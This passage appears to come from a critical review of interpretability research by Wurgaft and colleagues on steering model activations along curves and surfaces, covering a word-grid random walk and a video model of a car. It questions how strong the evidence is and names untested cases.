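The method also worked on two-dimensional surfaces. When a prompt described a random walk on a grid of words, steering could change the horizontal position while hardly affecting the vertical one. In a video model of a car in a valley, the straight path produced blurred or ambiguous pictures of the car, while the curved path moved it smoothly uphill. These pictures are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between distances in activations and outputs, because Wurgaft and colleagues computed this model's "output" probabilities from the activations' distances to the average activation for each position, which made some agreement inevitable.

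In all these tasks, the researchers knew the concept's order or layout in advance and used it to fit the curve or surface, which is an estimate with errors. In the language tasks, the concept also appeared directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested longer answers, quantities the model computes only as an intermediate step, or abstract behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. It is unclear whether a single curve or surface is the right description of such behaviours.
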